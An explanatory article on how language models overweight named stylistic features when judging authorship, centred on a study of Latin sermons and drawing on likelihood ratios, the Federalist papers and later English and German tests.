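# How language models overinterpret named linguistic features, and how their stated reasoning departs from their predictions

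## What does it mean to overinterpret a linguistic feature?

Overinterpreting a linguistic feature means giving it more weight as evidence than it deserves. When someone asks a large language model whether two passages share an author, or whether a machine wrote an essay, the model usually names features that a grammarian or critic would also name, and then gives an answer. If it overinterprets a feature, the text does contain that feature, but the model concludes too much from it. In the extreme case, called a deterministic reading, a single feature determines the model's answer.

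Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov (2024) report a clear example in *Sui Generis*. They gave several models pairs of passages from Latin sermons by early Christian preachers and asked whether the same person had written both. Leander, a sixth-century bishop of Seville, wrote both passages in one pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o described the first as relying on rhetorical questions and exclamations, such as "O infinita humilitatis documenta!" (roughly, "O boundless lessons in humility!"), and the second as more narrative, with many quotations from Solomon. Schmidt and colleagues found this description adequate, but GPT-4o wrongly concluded that the passages had different authors.

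A model's prediction is the answer it gives, here "different authors", and its stated reasoning is the explanation it gives before or after that answer. In the Leander case, every observation in the stated reasoning is true of the Latin. The mistake was the inference that a preacher who exclaims in one text would not quote Solomon at length in another.

### From a feature to an answer

Judging a text's author takes four steps: spotting a feature, describing it, weighing it and deciding. Spotting fails when the output misses a feature or reports one the text does not contain. Describing fails when the output gives the feature a wrong name, or calls it frequent when it occurs once. Weighing fails when the output gives the feature too much or too little weight. Deciding fails when the final answer does not fit the weighed evidence, for instance because it leaves out what historians already know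 about the texts.

A model overinterprets a linguistic feature when it gives the feature too much weight. Schmidt and colleagues use the word in this way when they write that models often end up "assuming a deterministic relationship" between stylistic patterns and the answer. The four steps describe the logic of the task, but a model may not compute them in this order, or at all. Whether the feature named in the stated reasoning contributed to the prediction is a separate question, which researchers study with an intervention test. They change one feature of the input and see whether the prediction changes.

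Whether an answer is right does not by itself show whether the judge weighed the evidence well. Weak evidence sometimes misleads even a judge who weighs it perfectly. And if half the pairs in a test have different authors, a judge who treats any contrast as proof that the authors differ will still be right about many of the pairs.

"Overinterpretation" has another sense in machine learning. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses it for image classifiers that stay confident after researchers mask 95% of an image and leave only pixels that mean nothing to people. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same sense to language models. Those pixels predict the label in the test data even though they look meaningless. Overinterpreting a rhetorical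 question is almost the opposite, because the question means a good deal to a reader but may predict very little.

### Features, tasks and scores

A named linguistic feature is a textual property with a name in grammar, rhetoric or stylistics. Examples include sentence length and rhetorical questions, which writers ask for effect without expecting an answer.

| Feature | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
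| Anaphora | Successive clauses open with the same word or phrase | "They came by night, they came by sea, they came alone." |
| Asyndeton | The writer leaves out conjunctions | "I came, I saw, I conquered." |
| Polysyndeton | The writer repeats conjunctions | "The wind rose and the rain fell and the river burst its banks." |
| Hyperbaton | Another word splits words that normally stand together | *magna cum laude*, "with great praise", where *cum* ("with") comes between adjective and noun |
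| Subordination | One clause depends on another | "Although the road was long, they walked." |
| Hedging | The writer softens a claim | "This may perhaps suggest a link." |

Any competent writer can use these features, so anything they reveal about authorship must come from how often a person uses them compared with other people.

The Leander question was one of authorship verification, which means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Authorship attribution means naming the author of a text, with or without a list of candidates. GPT-4o worked zero-shot, with instructions but no training examples.

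Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often, so studies also report precision and recall. Suppose a test contains 100 pairs by one author and 100 pairs by two, and a model answers "same author" 50 times, 45 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "same author" answers that are right, is 90%. Its recall, the share of the real same-author pairs that it finds, is 45%. A model that treated every difference in style as proof of two authors would tend to score like this, because it would seldom answer "same author" but would usually be right when it did. A general bias against answering "same author" could produce the same scores, so low recall suggests overinterpretation but doesn't prove it.

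Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict test. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps both qualities and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps a person do something, such as decide when to rely on the model.

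It is easy to write plausible commentary on style. GPT-4o's remarks on Leander quote the Latin and use a critic's vocabulary, and they would pass in a seminar. Their plausibility doesn't settle whether they describe what drove the prediction or whether they overstate the evidence, and these two questions are independent. If the rhetorical questions did drive the prediction, the explanation was faithful and the model gave the feature too much weight. If something else drove it, such as the difference in subject matter, the explanation was a rationalisation, meaning stated reasoning composed to fit a prediction that something else produced. It would still overstate what rhetorical questions prove about authorship.

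### How much a feature can prove

Forensic scientists have a standard way to express the weight of a piece of evidence, and it applies to anaphora as well as to DNA. They ask how probable the evidence would be if one hypothesis were true, and how probable if the other were, and divide:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if one author wrote both) ÷ P(evidence, if two authors wrote them)

A ratio above 1 favours one author, a ratio below 1 favours two, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, if the ratio would be near 1 whatever the expert observed, the method may be unable to address the issue, and the expert should tell the client so.

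Both halves of the fraction matter. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) describes them as similarity and typicality. Two sermons that both quote Scripture are similar, but so are most pairs of sermons, so the resemblance is almost no evidence that one person wrote both. Likewise, a difference is evidence against single authorship only to the extent that it is more common between texts by two authors than between texts by one.

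Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a conclusion. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The initial odds represent what a person had reason to believe before looking at the evidence. The corresponding probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The classic demonstration is *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), which used word counts to try to settle who wrote twelve of the *Federalist* papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. Hamilton and Madison later both claimed to have written the twelve.

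The hardest obstacle was that Hamilton and Madison wrote alike. In an earlier count, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. A critic could correctly say that a disputed paper has long, elaborate sentences, but this would not help determine which of the two wrote it.

The best single marker they ever found was the word "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand, an eighteenfold difference. For contrast, Mosteller and Wallace give a simplified example in which a 2,000-word paper would contain "because" 0.9 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and 1.0 times if Madison did. They model such counts with the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events scattered at random. If *h* and *m* are the average counts for Hamilton and Madison, then a paper with *x* uses of the word has this likelihood ratio in Hamilton's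 favour:

likelihood ratio = (*h* ÷ *m*)^*x* × e^(*m* − *h*)

The table compares the two words for a paper of 2,000 words. The figures for "upon" are calculated from the rounded rates, which give averages of 6 uses for Hamilton and one third of a use for Madison.

| Uses in the paper | Ratio for "upon" | Ratio for "because" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
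| 3 | 20 | 0.81 |

A Federalist paper with no "upon" favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1, and one with three uses favours Hamilton by 20 to 1. No plausible count of "because" shifts the odds by more than about a quarter. Even "upon" gives little evidence for either man when a paper uses it exactly twice.

Initial odds can also outweigh fairly strong evidence. In another of their examples, a 2,000-word paper contains "also" four times, which is about ten times as probable if Madison wrote the paper as if Hamilton did. A historian who began 99.9% sure of Hamilton should still hold odds of about 100 to 1 for Hamilton after seeing that count. Expert witnesses often mistake the likelihood ratio for the final odds, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator supplies wording for reports that warns courts against it.

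Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers, though they called their evidence on No. 55 weak, at about 80 to 1. They used thirty words, not just "upon", and credited most of the strength of their odds to "independent fairly modest contributions from many variables". Because the frequencies of some words are correlated, they suggested reducing the logarithm of the odds by about 9%, and by a further 15% or so to account for a shortcut in the estimation. Where they calculated odds of millions to one, they thought that even thousands to one might be a bit extreme after allowing for blunders and for events outside the model.

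A later critique, *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, questions the choice of comparison texts and points to the many small changes that editors made to the essays. The second objection has some force for a marker as strong as "upon". Mosteller and Wallace report that restoring one "upon" that an editor had deleted from No. 58 moves the odds on that paper about sixteenfold towards Hamilton. The other evidence for Madison was strong enough to outweigh this change.

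They also chose and weighted words using half of the papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. "Upon" still distinguished the two authors, but for the group of words they had suspected of depending on topic, the gap between the authors shrank from 1.3 standard deviations to 0.3. Features tend to look less telling in new texts than in the texts where they were first noticed. A language model that reads two short passages and reports the sharpest contrast between them chooses and weighs its evidence on the same few hundred words, and its stated reasoning includes no check against other text.

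The *Federalist* problem was also unusually narrow, with two candidates and a great deal of known writing by each. Luyckx and Daelemans warn in *Authorship Attribution and Verification with Many Authors and Limited Data* that studies of a few authors overestimate the importance of the features that separate them. "Upon" distinguishes Hamilton from Madison, but there is no reason to expect it to distinguish Hamilton from everyone else who wrote pamphlets in the 1780s. Verification is a broader problem, because if Leander didn't write both texts, anyone else could have written one of them.

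### A weak feature, worked through

In an invented example, someone compares thousands of pairs of sermons by known authors. The two texts differ noticeably in their use of rhetorical questions in 40% of same-author pairs and 50% of different-author pairs. When a new pair differs in this way, the likelihood ratio for shared authorship is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. If the odds of shared authorship were even before, they are now 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44%.

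So the difference is evidence, and it moves the estimate by six percentage points. A deterministic reading would move it to 0%, which would be correct only if no author ever varied in this respect and the 40% in the example were therefore 0%.

A yes-or-no question hides the difference between those two readings. With a 44% chance that the author is the same, "different authors" is still the better guess, so a careful judge, who is 56% sure, and a careless one give the same answer and differ only in confidence. Suppose someone used this feature alone, answering "different authors" whenever the texts differed on it and "same author" whenever they matched. On a test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, they would be right 55% of the time.

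Weak differences add up when they are independent. Five of them, each with a ratio of 0.8, multiply to 0.33 and lower the probability of shared authorship to about 25%. Lowering it below 5% would take fourteen.

Stylistic features are rarely independent, however. A preacher facing a crowd may ask more questions, shorten the sentences, drop the subordinate clauses and address the listeners directly, all because there is a crowd. If five such differences always appear together, the last four add nothing to the first and the probability stays at 44%. Real cases fall somewhere between 44% and 25%, and a list of five bullet points in a model's explanation doesn't show where. Statistical scoring methods can similarly overestimate the strength of the evidence when texts are long or highly repetitive, which is why Barlow and colleagues designed their corrections.

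A list of differences may also mislead by omitting the features that match. On the invented figures, two texts match in their use of rhetorical questions in 60% of one-author pairs and 50% of two-author pairs, so a match has a ratio of 1.2. If five of ten independent features of this kind match and five differ, the combined ratio is about 0.82 and the probability of shared authorship is about 45%, close to the initial 50%. An explanation that mentioned only the five differences would make the probability look like 25%.

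### Why one author's texts differ

The 40% in the example stands for variation within a single author's writing, which a deterministic reading leaves out. The Forensic Science Regulator expects experts to allow for variability within sources as well as between them, and one author's writing can vary widely.

Topic is the simplest cause. Mosteller and Wallace tabulated the word "war" in 48 papers by Hamilton, some of them from outside the *Federalist*. It was absent from 23 and reached a rate of at least 14 per thousand words in one. They called such words contextual and considered them dangerous. Pronouns and auxiliary verbs look like neutral grammar, but they turned out to be risky too. The study therefore relied on words such as "of", "by" and "to", whose rates stay fairly steady across subjects.

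Rhetorical features are not steady in this way, because writers use them to suit a purpose. A preacher may use exclamations in a sermon for a feast day and a chain of quotations to explain a difficult verse. Schmidt and colleagues note that sermons vary widely in style, depending on the occasion, the intended audience and the underlying material. The genre's conventions also lead preachers to use the same themes and devices. Rhetorical features are therefore weaker evidence of authorship, since one preacher's sermons differ more often and different preachers' sermons resemble each other more often.

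A likelihood ratio measured on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another. Barlow and colleagues explain the problem in terms of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Scores from authorship methods usually aren't calibrated, so analysts adjust them using pairs of texts whose authorship is known. Those texts must resemble the ones in the case, because language use varies with context, and for something like a threatening letter there may be few similar texts. GPT-4o wrote that the rhetorical strategies in the Leander passages "differ significantly" without any such calibration.

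Statistical methods also fail on some texts. Maciej Eder, a specialist in computational stylistics, tested novels one at a time against a collection of a hundred. In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* he suggests that genre, chronology or translation sometimes overshadows the author's own signal. His tests never matched a few novels, including Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, to the right author, however long the sample. Such failures are easy to see when the author is known, but there is no way to check directly whether an anonymous text is one of these difficult cases.

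### Why short passages make it worse

The rate of a feature in a short passage depends partly on where the passage happens to begin and end. *Does Size Matter?* (Eder, 2010) tested how much text is needed to identify an author. Eder drew samples of 500 words from texts of known authorship, then 600, and so on up to 20,000, and checked how often a standard method based on word frequencies picked the right author. With English novels, samples under 5,000 words gave poor results, and he called those under 3,000 "simply disastrous". Latin prose needed only about 2,500 words. Eder (2015) put the minimum at between 2,500 and about 5,000 words, depending on the collection, and found that changing the method did not alter it.

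Eder has since revised the figure downwards, finding in the test that included *Catriona* that fewer than 2,000 words were enough for many novels. These limits apply to methods that count words, and a method that uses other properties of a text might need fewer. But the lower figure comes from samples of words drawn at random from across a whole book. In the 2010 experiments, continuous passages always gave worse results than random words, and language models are normally given continuous passages.

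The Leander passages ran to about 500 words each. Rhetorical devices are rarer than words like "of", so a passage of that length contains very few. To use invented figures again, a preacher might ask four rhetorical questions per thousand words in everything he writes, scattered at random. A 500-word passage will contain two on average, but about one passage in seven will contain none. In about one pair of such passages out of five, the counts will differ by three or more.

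## What happened when models judged the authorship of Latin sermons?

The claim that models overinterpret named features comes from a few paragraphs of discussion in the Latin sermon study. Schmidt and colleagues were testing whether historians could use general-purpose language models on texts of doubtful authorship when they noticed the error in the explanations that accompanied wrong answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, in the versions available in July and August 2024. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores give context for the observation but don't show what models can do now.

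### The texts and the prompts

The passages came from the Patristic Sermon Textual Archive, a collection of Latin preaching from the early Church. Schmidt and colleagues chose 22 of its 62 authors, who preached between the third and seventh centuries. The amount of text per author ranges from about 2.5 million words for Augustine of Hippo to about 9,000 for Potamius of Lisbon. The researchers cut each sermon, letter or tract into passages of roughly 500 words, keeping sentences whole. Authorship is hard to judge in sermons because preachers worked from the same Bible and church calendar, so subject matter reveals less about the author than it would in blogs.

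In each of three rounds, every preacher contributed five same-author pairs and five different-author pairs, for a total of 220 pairs a round and 660 in all. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore score 50%.

Some labels may be ambiguous. Origen and Basil of Caesarea wrote in Greek, and the archive holds their sermons in Latin translations by Rufinus. A pair with one passage from each would be labeled as having different authors, even though Rufinus wrote the Latin in both. Random sampling would rarely produce such a pair. Some same-author pairs may also be easier than others because both passages come from a single sermon and share its subject. Schmidt and colleagues took an author's two passages from different works in a separate attribution test, but they mention no such rule for these pairs.

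Every prompt asked the model to act as an experienced philologist, a scholar of historical texts, and to decide whether one person had probably written both passages, without guessing who. The simplest prompt contained only this task. Another added that the model should base its reasoning on writing style. The most detailed, which Schmidt and colleagues call historically informed prompting, added an expert's list of features based on scholarship about Latin sermons:

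- morphology, such as affixes, declension and verb endings
- syntax, including sentence structure, tense and mood
- rhetorical figures
- the use of the Bible, meaning how the preacher introduces, frames and connects quotations
- vocabulary, including compound and modal verbs, words that mark the structure of an argument, function words and rare words
- tone, such as moralising, philosophical or affectionate

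Each of the three prompts came in two versions, with and without an instruction to disregard topic and content.

The expert's list mixes evidence of very different quality. Function words are the kind of marker that worked for attributing the *Federalist* papers, while tone and rhetorical figures change with the occasion. The prompt listed these features without indicating how much a difference in any of them should count.

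Schmidt and colleagues took the idea of supplying a list from *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), where it had sharply improved GPT-4's results on English texts. They expected a similar gain on Latin.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three rounds, with the reported spread.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large |
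|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 78 ± 2 | 72 ± 1 | 56 ± 2 | 56 ± 3 |
| Attend to style | 80 ± 2 | 70 ± 5 | 56 ± 4 | 56 ± 1 |
| Expert list | 75 ± 1 | 67 ± 4 | 57 ± 2 | 54 ± 6 |
| Task only, ignore topic | 70 ± 3 | 68 ± 1 | 52 ± 4 | 54 ± 3 |
| Attend to style, ignore topic | 70 ± 3 | 67 ± 3 | 55 ± 7 | 53 ± 6 |
| Expert list, ignore topic | 71 ± 1 | 61 ± 3 | 54 ± 1 | 54 ± 5 |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the expert list generally made results worse for every model except Gemini, but several of the drops are small. GPT-4o scored three points lower with the list than with the task alone, which is about the size of the two spreads combined. Its drop is clearer when compared with the style prompt, where it scored five points higher than with the list. Claude scored five points lower with the list than with the task alone, but its score with the list varied by four points. Mistral's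 two-point drop is well within its spread. With 660 pairs, chance differences in which pairs were chosen could also move a score near 78% by about three points either way. The list plainly didn't help, and it probably hurt GPT-4o compared with the looser instruction to attend to style.

Telling the models to ignore topic affected GPT-4o more than the list did. It lowered GPT-4o's score by eight points with the task-only prompt and ten with the style prompt. With this instruction, GPT-4o scored 70 or 71% on all three prompts, so the list made no difference. Under the same instruction, the list lowered Claude's score by seven points, which is well outside the spreads.

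The study compared the models with two simpler methods. A conventional classifier trained on short sequences of characters scored 58%. The other method used LaBerta, a smaller language model trained on Latin, to turn each passage into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were. Schmidt and colleagues report an accuracy of 69% for this method, but the precision of 54% and recall of 93% they also report would give about 57%, since half the pairs shared an author. If the precision and recall are correct, GPT-4o's lead over LaBerta with the task-only prompt was 21 points rather than nine.

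### The pairs that Claude missed

Precision and recall show what kind of mistakes the models made. In this table, each cell gives precision first and recall second, in percent.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 90 / 63 | 98 / 45 | 73 / 18 | 54 / 76 |
| Attend to style | 89 / 68 | 99 / 40 | 84 / 15 | 54 / 76 |
| Expert list | 88 / 57 | 98 / 34 | 77 / 21 | 53 / 75 |
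| Task only, ignore topic | 95 / 43 | 99 / 37 | 57 / 21 | 54 / 56 |
| Attend to style, ignore topic | 95 / 43 | 99 / 34 | 82 / 12 | 53 / 47 |
| Expert list, ignore topic | 96 / 43 | 100 / 22 | 84 / 11 | 53 / 63 |

The most lopsided result came from Claude when it was given the expert list and told to ignore topic. Each round contained 110 same-author pairs and 110 different-author pairs. Claude's recall of 22% means that it found about 24 of the same-author pairs, and its precision of 100% means that it never attributed passages by two different preachers to the same author. It therefore judged about 134 of the 220 pairs correctly, which gives the 61% in the accuracy table.

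A model that takes any stylistic difference as proof of two authors would produce this pattern. Two 500-word passages by one preacher will nearly always differ in something on a list that runs from verb endings to tone. A longer list would give such a model more places to find a difference, and Claude's recall fell when it received the list, from 45% to 34% without the topic instruction and from 37% to 22% with it. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and Schmidt and colleagues did not test it.

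The problem with this inference is that a rule based only on weak features would also have produced false matches. In the earlier invented example, a feature differs in 40% of same-author pairs and 50% of different-author pairs. A judge who checked three such independent features, and answered "same author" only if none differed, would find 22% of the same-author pairs (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), as Claude did. But the judge would also match 12.5% of the different-author pairs, or about 14 in each round, while Claude matched none in any round. Claude's few "same author" answers must have depended on something more informative, perhaps distinctive wording or closely shared subject matter.

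A general tendency to answer "different authors" would also explain the low recall. Huang and colleagues noticed this tendency in tests with unequal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. They suggest that models learn to detect differences better than similarities because their training data contain many authors but often little text by each. In the Latin study, the topic instruction may have strengthened the tendency, because it described all the texts as thematically similar and so gave the models a reason to discount resemblances.

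The four models also differed from one another. When the prompt gave only the task, Mistral answered "same author" for about 70% of the pairs and was right little more than half the time, so it showed no sign of treating differences as decisive. Gemini found even fewer same-author pairs than Claude, but with the task-only prompt about a quarter of its matches were wrong. Low recall with very high precision appeared mainly in Claude, and in GPT-4o when it had to ignore topic.

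Schmidt and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same answer. Agreement was generally higher when the prompt told the models to ignore topic, which the researchers take as a sign that such prompts move models towards features unrelated to subject matter. But much of the agreement can be explained by how often the models answered "different authors". With the expert list and the topic instruction, Claude and Gemini agreed on 88% of pairs. Claude answered "different authors" for about 89% of pairs and Gemini for about 93%, so they would have agreed on about 84% even if their answers had been unrelated.

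### What the explanations got right and wrong

According to Schmidt and colleagues, the models were generally good at finding the listed features when a prompt asked for them. They pointed out anaphora, asyndeton, polysyndeton and hyperbaton in the Latin. But "in many cases" they went wrong when they used those features to judge authorship. The paper supports this with two explanations written by GPT-4o.

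In one, the Leander case, GPT-4o contrasted the exclamations in one passage with the quotations from Solomon in the other. Both observations match headings in the expert list (rhetorical figures and the use of the Bible). The same preacher could easily vary both from day to day.

In the other explanation, GPT-4o compared two sermons by Caesarius, bishop of Arles in southern Gaul in the early sixth century. It described the first as more complex and formal, with longer sentences and more subordinate clauses, and quoted a balanced line that includes "constantiam mansuetudo commendet, iustitiam lenitas temperet" (roughly, "let gentleness commend your firmness and mildness temper your justice"). It found shorter sentences and a more conversational tone in the second, and quoted a question, "quis est hic, et laudabimus eum?" ("who is he, that we may praise him?"). The quotations support this contrast,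 but GPT-4o again mistook it for a difference between two writers.

The Latin suggests a more ordinary reason for the contrast. The balanced line appears to be advice to one person in authority, since its sentence uses the singular "your". In the other sermon, the preacher wonders aloud whether anyone "here" fits a description, as one would before a congregation. Caesarius had reason to write formally for one occasion and conversationally for the other. The question that GPT-4o quoted comes from the biblical book of Ecclesiasticus, so the phrasing isn't his. It shows that the preacher was explaining a verse, which every preacher in the archive did.

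These two cases show that the error happens, but not how often. Schmidt and colleagues write that similar examples are easy to find, but they call their reading of the output "very superficial" and give no count of overinterpreted cases. Their examples come from wrong answers, and the same reasoning may well have accompanied right ones. When two different preachers wrote the passages, a model that lists a few contrasts and treats them as decisive reaches the correct answer, so nobody has cause to examine its explanation. A proper count would have to cover both right and wrong answers. Such a count is possible because Schmidt and colleagues published all the responses, including nearly 16,000 for the verification test.

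### Did the models go by meaning instead?

Because there were so many such cases, Schmidt and colleagues checked whether subject matter was influencing the answers. They used an OpenAI model to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then correlated the similarity of the two embeddings in each pair with the models' results. They concluded that GPT-4o and Claude "largely relied on the meaning of the texts", even when told to ignore it, and that the prompt made little difference to the correlation. For Gemini, the correlation weakened as the prompts became more detailed.

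The paper describes the correlated quantity as the models' predictions in its methods section, but as the correctness of their answers in its discussion. These would give different results. If a model answered "same author" whenever two passages were about the same thing, its predictions would correlate strongly with similarity. Its correctness might not correlate with similarity at all, because it would be right about similar passages by the same author and wrong about similar passages by different authors.

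Even a strong correlation between content similarity and the models' predictions wouldn't prove that the models judged by content. Two passages by the same preacher are probably more similar in content than two by different preachers, so a judge who accurately judged style alone would also answer "same author" more often when the content was similar. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how strongly content similarity correlates with the true answers, or to change a passage's subject while keeping its style.

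The recall figures give the conclusion some indirect support. GPT-4o found between 57% and 68% of same-author pairs when it was free to use content, and 43% with each of the three prompts that told it not to. Shared content had apparently been helping it recognise when two passages were by the same preacher. But the instruction may also have made GPT-4o more reluctant to match any two passages. Oddly, too, the instruction hardly changed the answers' correlation with meaning, even though it had such a large effect on the answers themselves.

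If subject matter did drive the predictions, GPT-4o's remarks about exclamations and subordinate clauses were at least partly rationalisations. The Latin study can't show whether this happened in any particular case.

### Choosing among several preachers

Schmidt and colleagues also ran an attribution test, using only GPT-4o because the other models had done poorly in preliminary trials. GPT-4o received an unlabelled passage and one labelled passage by each of 5, 10, 15 or 22 candidates, and had to identify who wrote the unlabelled one.

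GPT-4o did better than guessing but usually worse than LaBerta. With 22 candidates and 500-word passages, GPT-4o was right 14% to 21% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 36% for LaBerta and under 5% for guessing. GPT-4o did best with five candidates and 250-word passages, where it was right 68% of the time and LaBerta 48%.

Schmidt and colleagues report that the expert list hurt performance here too, but the figures are mixed. With 22 candidates and 500-word passages, GPT-4o scored 21% with or without the list. With 250-word passages, it scored 22% with the list and 18% without. With 15 candidates and 500-word passages, its best score, 39%, came from the prompt that included both the list and the topic instruction. The samples were also small. Each five-candidate score comes from 25 questions, so one answer changes it by four points.

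### Why a list helped with English blogs and emails

Huang and colleagues call their method linguistically informed prompting. They used two English collections, one of blog posts from 2004 and earlier and one of emails from managers at the energy company Enron. Their most detailed prompt told the model to ignore topic and consider phrasal verbs, modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, affixes, quantities, humour, sarcasm, typographical errors and misspellings. They took these features from forensic linguistics. Of the three other prompts, one gave only the task, one told the model to ignore differences in topic, and one told it to focus on grammar.

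The gains were largest in attribution. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's weighted F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, averaged across authors.

| Prompt | Blogs, 10 candidates | Blogs, 20 candidates | Emails, 10 candidates | Emails, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 36.7 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 67.2 |
| Ignore topic | 36.7 | 40.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Focus on grammar | 58.9 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
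| Feature list | 84.5 | 60.5 | 88.9 | 77.2 |

The jump from 36.7 to 84.5 is far larger than any effect in the Latin study, but the test had only 30 questions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 11 correctly with the task-only prompt and 26 with the list. With 20 candidate bloggers, it scored less than a point higher with the list than with the short instruction to focus on grammar. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained from the list on blogs, but on emails with ten candidates it scored 22.2 with the list and 23.3 without. In verification, where Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of 30 pairs, most models also did best with the list.

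Schmidt and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feature on each list, arguing that spelling and punctuation mistakes point to an author much more directly than features of Latin prose do. This is plausible because a blogger may misspell a common word whatever the subject, and few others may make the same mistake, so the error can be strong evidence of authorship. Ancient sermons offer little evidence of this kind because copyists and editors changed their spelling and supplied punctuation. Schmidt and colleagues add that authorship analysis of short texts is largely intuitive, and that detailed instructions may stop a model from using what it already knows.

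Huang and colleagues ran a test that could support the first part of this explanation, but their account of it is inconsistent. They say they left out one feature at a time. If so, GPT-4 Turbo's score on blogs fell furthest, to 46.7, without misspellings, and stayed at 75.6 without affixes or without quantities. Misspellings would then have mattered most, as Schmidt and colleagues suppose. Yet Huang and colleagues conclude that affixes and quantities were crucial. This would follow only if each prompt named just one feature, and in that case misspellings were the least useful of the ten.

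The two studies also differ in language, genre and model, so the lists may not fully explain the different results. The large gains in the English study came in attribution. The Latin list had no consistent effect on attribution and did its clearest harm in verification.

In one of the English examples, a list of linguistic features led GPT-4 to the right answer for poor reasons. The model compared two film reviews by the same person, one of a teen comedy and one of a Stephen King film. Given only the task, it answered "different authors" because the films differed. When prompted to focus on grammar, it gave the same answer and stated that only one review used parentheses, although both do. Given the feature list, it correctly answered "same author", citing humour, modal verbs and an informal tone in both reviews. It also mentioned occasional ellipses, which neither review contains. Many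 film reviewers are humorous and informal, so the similarities it cited were no better evidence than the contrasts that misled GPT-4o about Leander, though this time they happened to favour the right answer.

Huang and colleagues present such explanations as evidence of how linguistic features influence a model's predictions. They support this with word clouds, which show that GPT-4 used more linguistic terms when it had the list. But a model told to consider humour and sarcasm will probably mention them whether or not they affect its answer.

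### Later tests

The English feature list has not consistently helped other models. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models with the same four prompts and the same set of bloggers. Qwen2.5-7B got 13 of 30 questions right with each of the three simpler prompts and 12 with the feature list. Mixtral did slightly worse with the list than with only the task, and Gemma 2 did slightly better. With ten other bloggers chosen at random, the list lowered Gemma's accuracy from 26.6% to 10%.

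Habib and colleagues also replaced each blogger's writing sample with a short description of the blogger's style, which a model had written from that sample. They compared four prompts for the description. A "discriminative" prompt gave the best or joint best accuracy for all three models, up to 33.3%. A "linguistic" prompt gave the worst accuracy for Mixtral (13.3%) and Gemma (16.6%), which may be because an accurate account of someone's grammar can apply equally well to the other candidates. These comparisons are also rough, because each score is based on only 30 questions.

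*GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5, on 480 pairs of German texts from Reddit and Twitter. GPT-5 did better with a short, plain question than with the English feature list or a German version of it. The German version left out humour and misspellings and listed grammatical categories such as word order, case and mood, which makes it closer to the Latin expert's list. The lists may not have caused the lower scores, because those prompts also told GPT-5 to think step by step, while the short one asked only for a yes or no.

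GPT-5 may also have missed many same-author pairs. A smaller model that Kiefer and colleagues had trained on such pairs scored only three points higher than GPT-5 in accuracy but eight points higher in F1, which falls when a model misses many of the pairs it should find.

*Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up to the Latin study and shares all three of that study's authors, but it used English. The models read a series of sentences from Reddit discussions and marked where the author changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best by a wide margin, while GPT-4o, the strongest model on the Latin sermons, scored only a little above random guessing. The prompt included Huang and colleagues' feature list, but there was no comparison without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the list helped.

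Claude's mistakes in this task resemble its mistakes on the sermons. Its error rate rose with the number of author changes it marked, but was only weakly related to the actual number of changes. Römisch and colleagues infer that Claude tends to mark too many changes, attributing one author's text to two.

They also looked at meaning again by correlating the similarity of neighbouring sentences with Claude's predictions. The correlations were weak, from about −0.2 on the easiest texts to −0.1 on the hardest. A negative value means that Claude marked more changes between dissimilar sentences. They suggest that newer models may depend less on content than earlier work had reported. The comparison with the Latin study is loose, however, since single sentences from Reddit carry much less content than 500 words of a sermon. They call it an open question whether feature lists help with historical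 languages, but say that their own research, "with reservations", suggests the lists do not.

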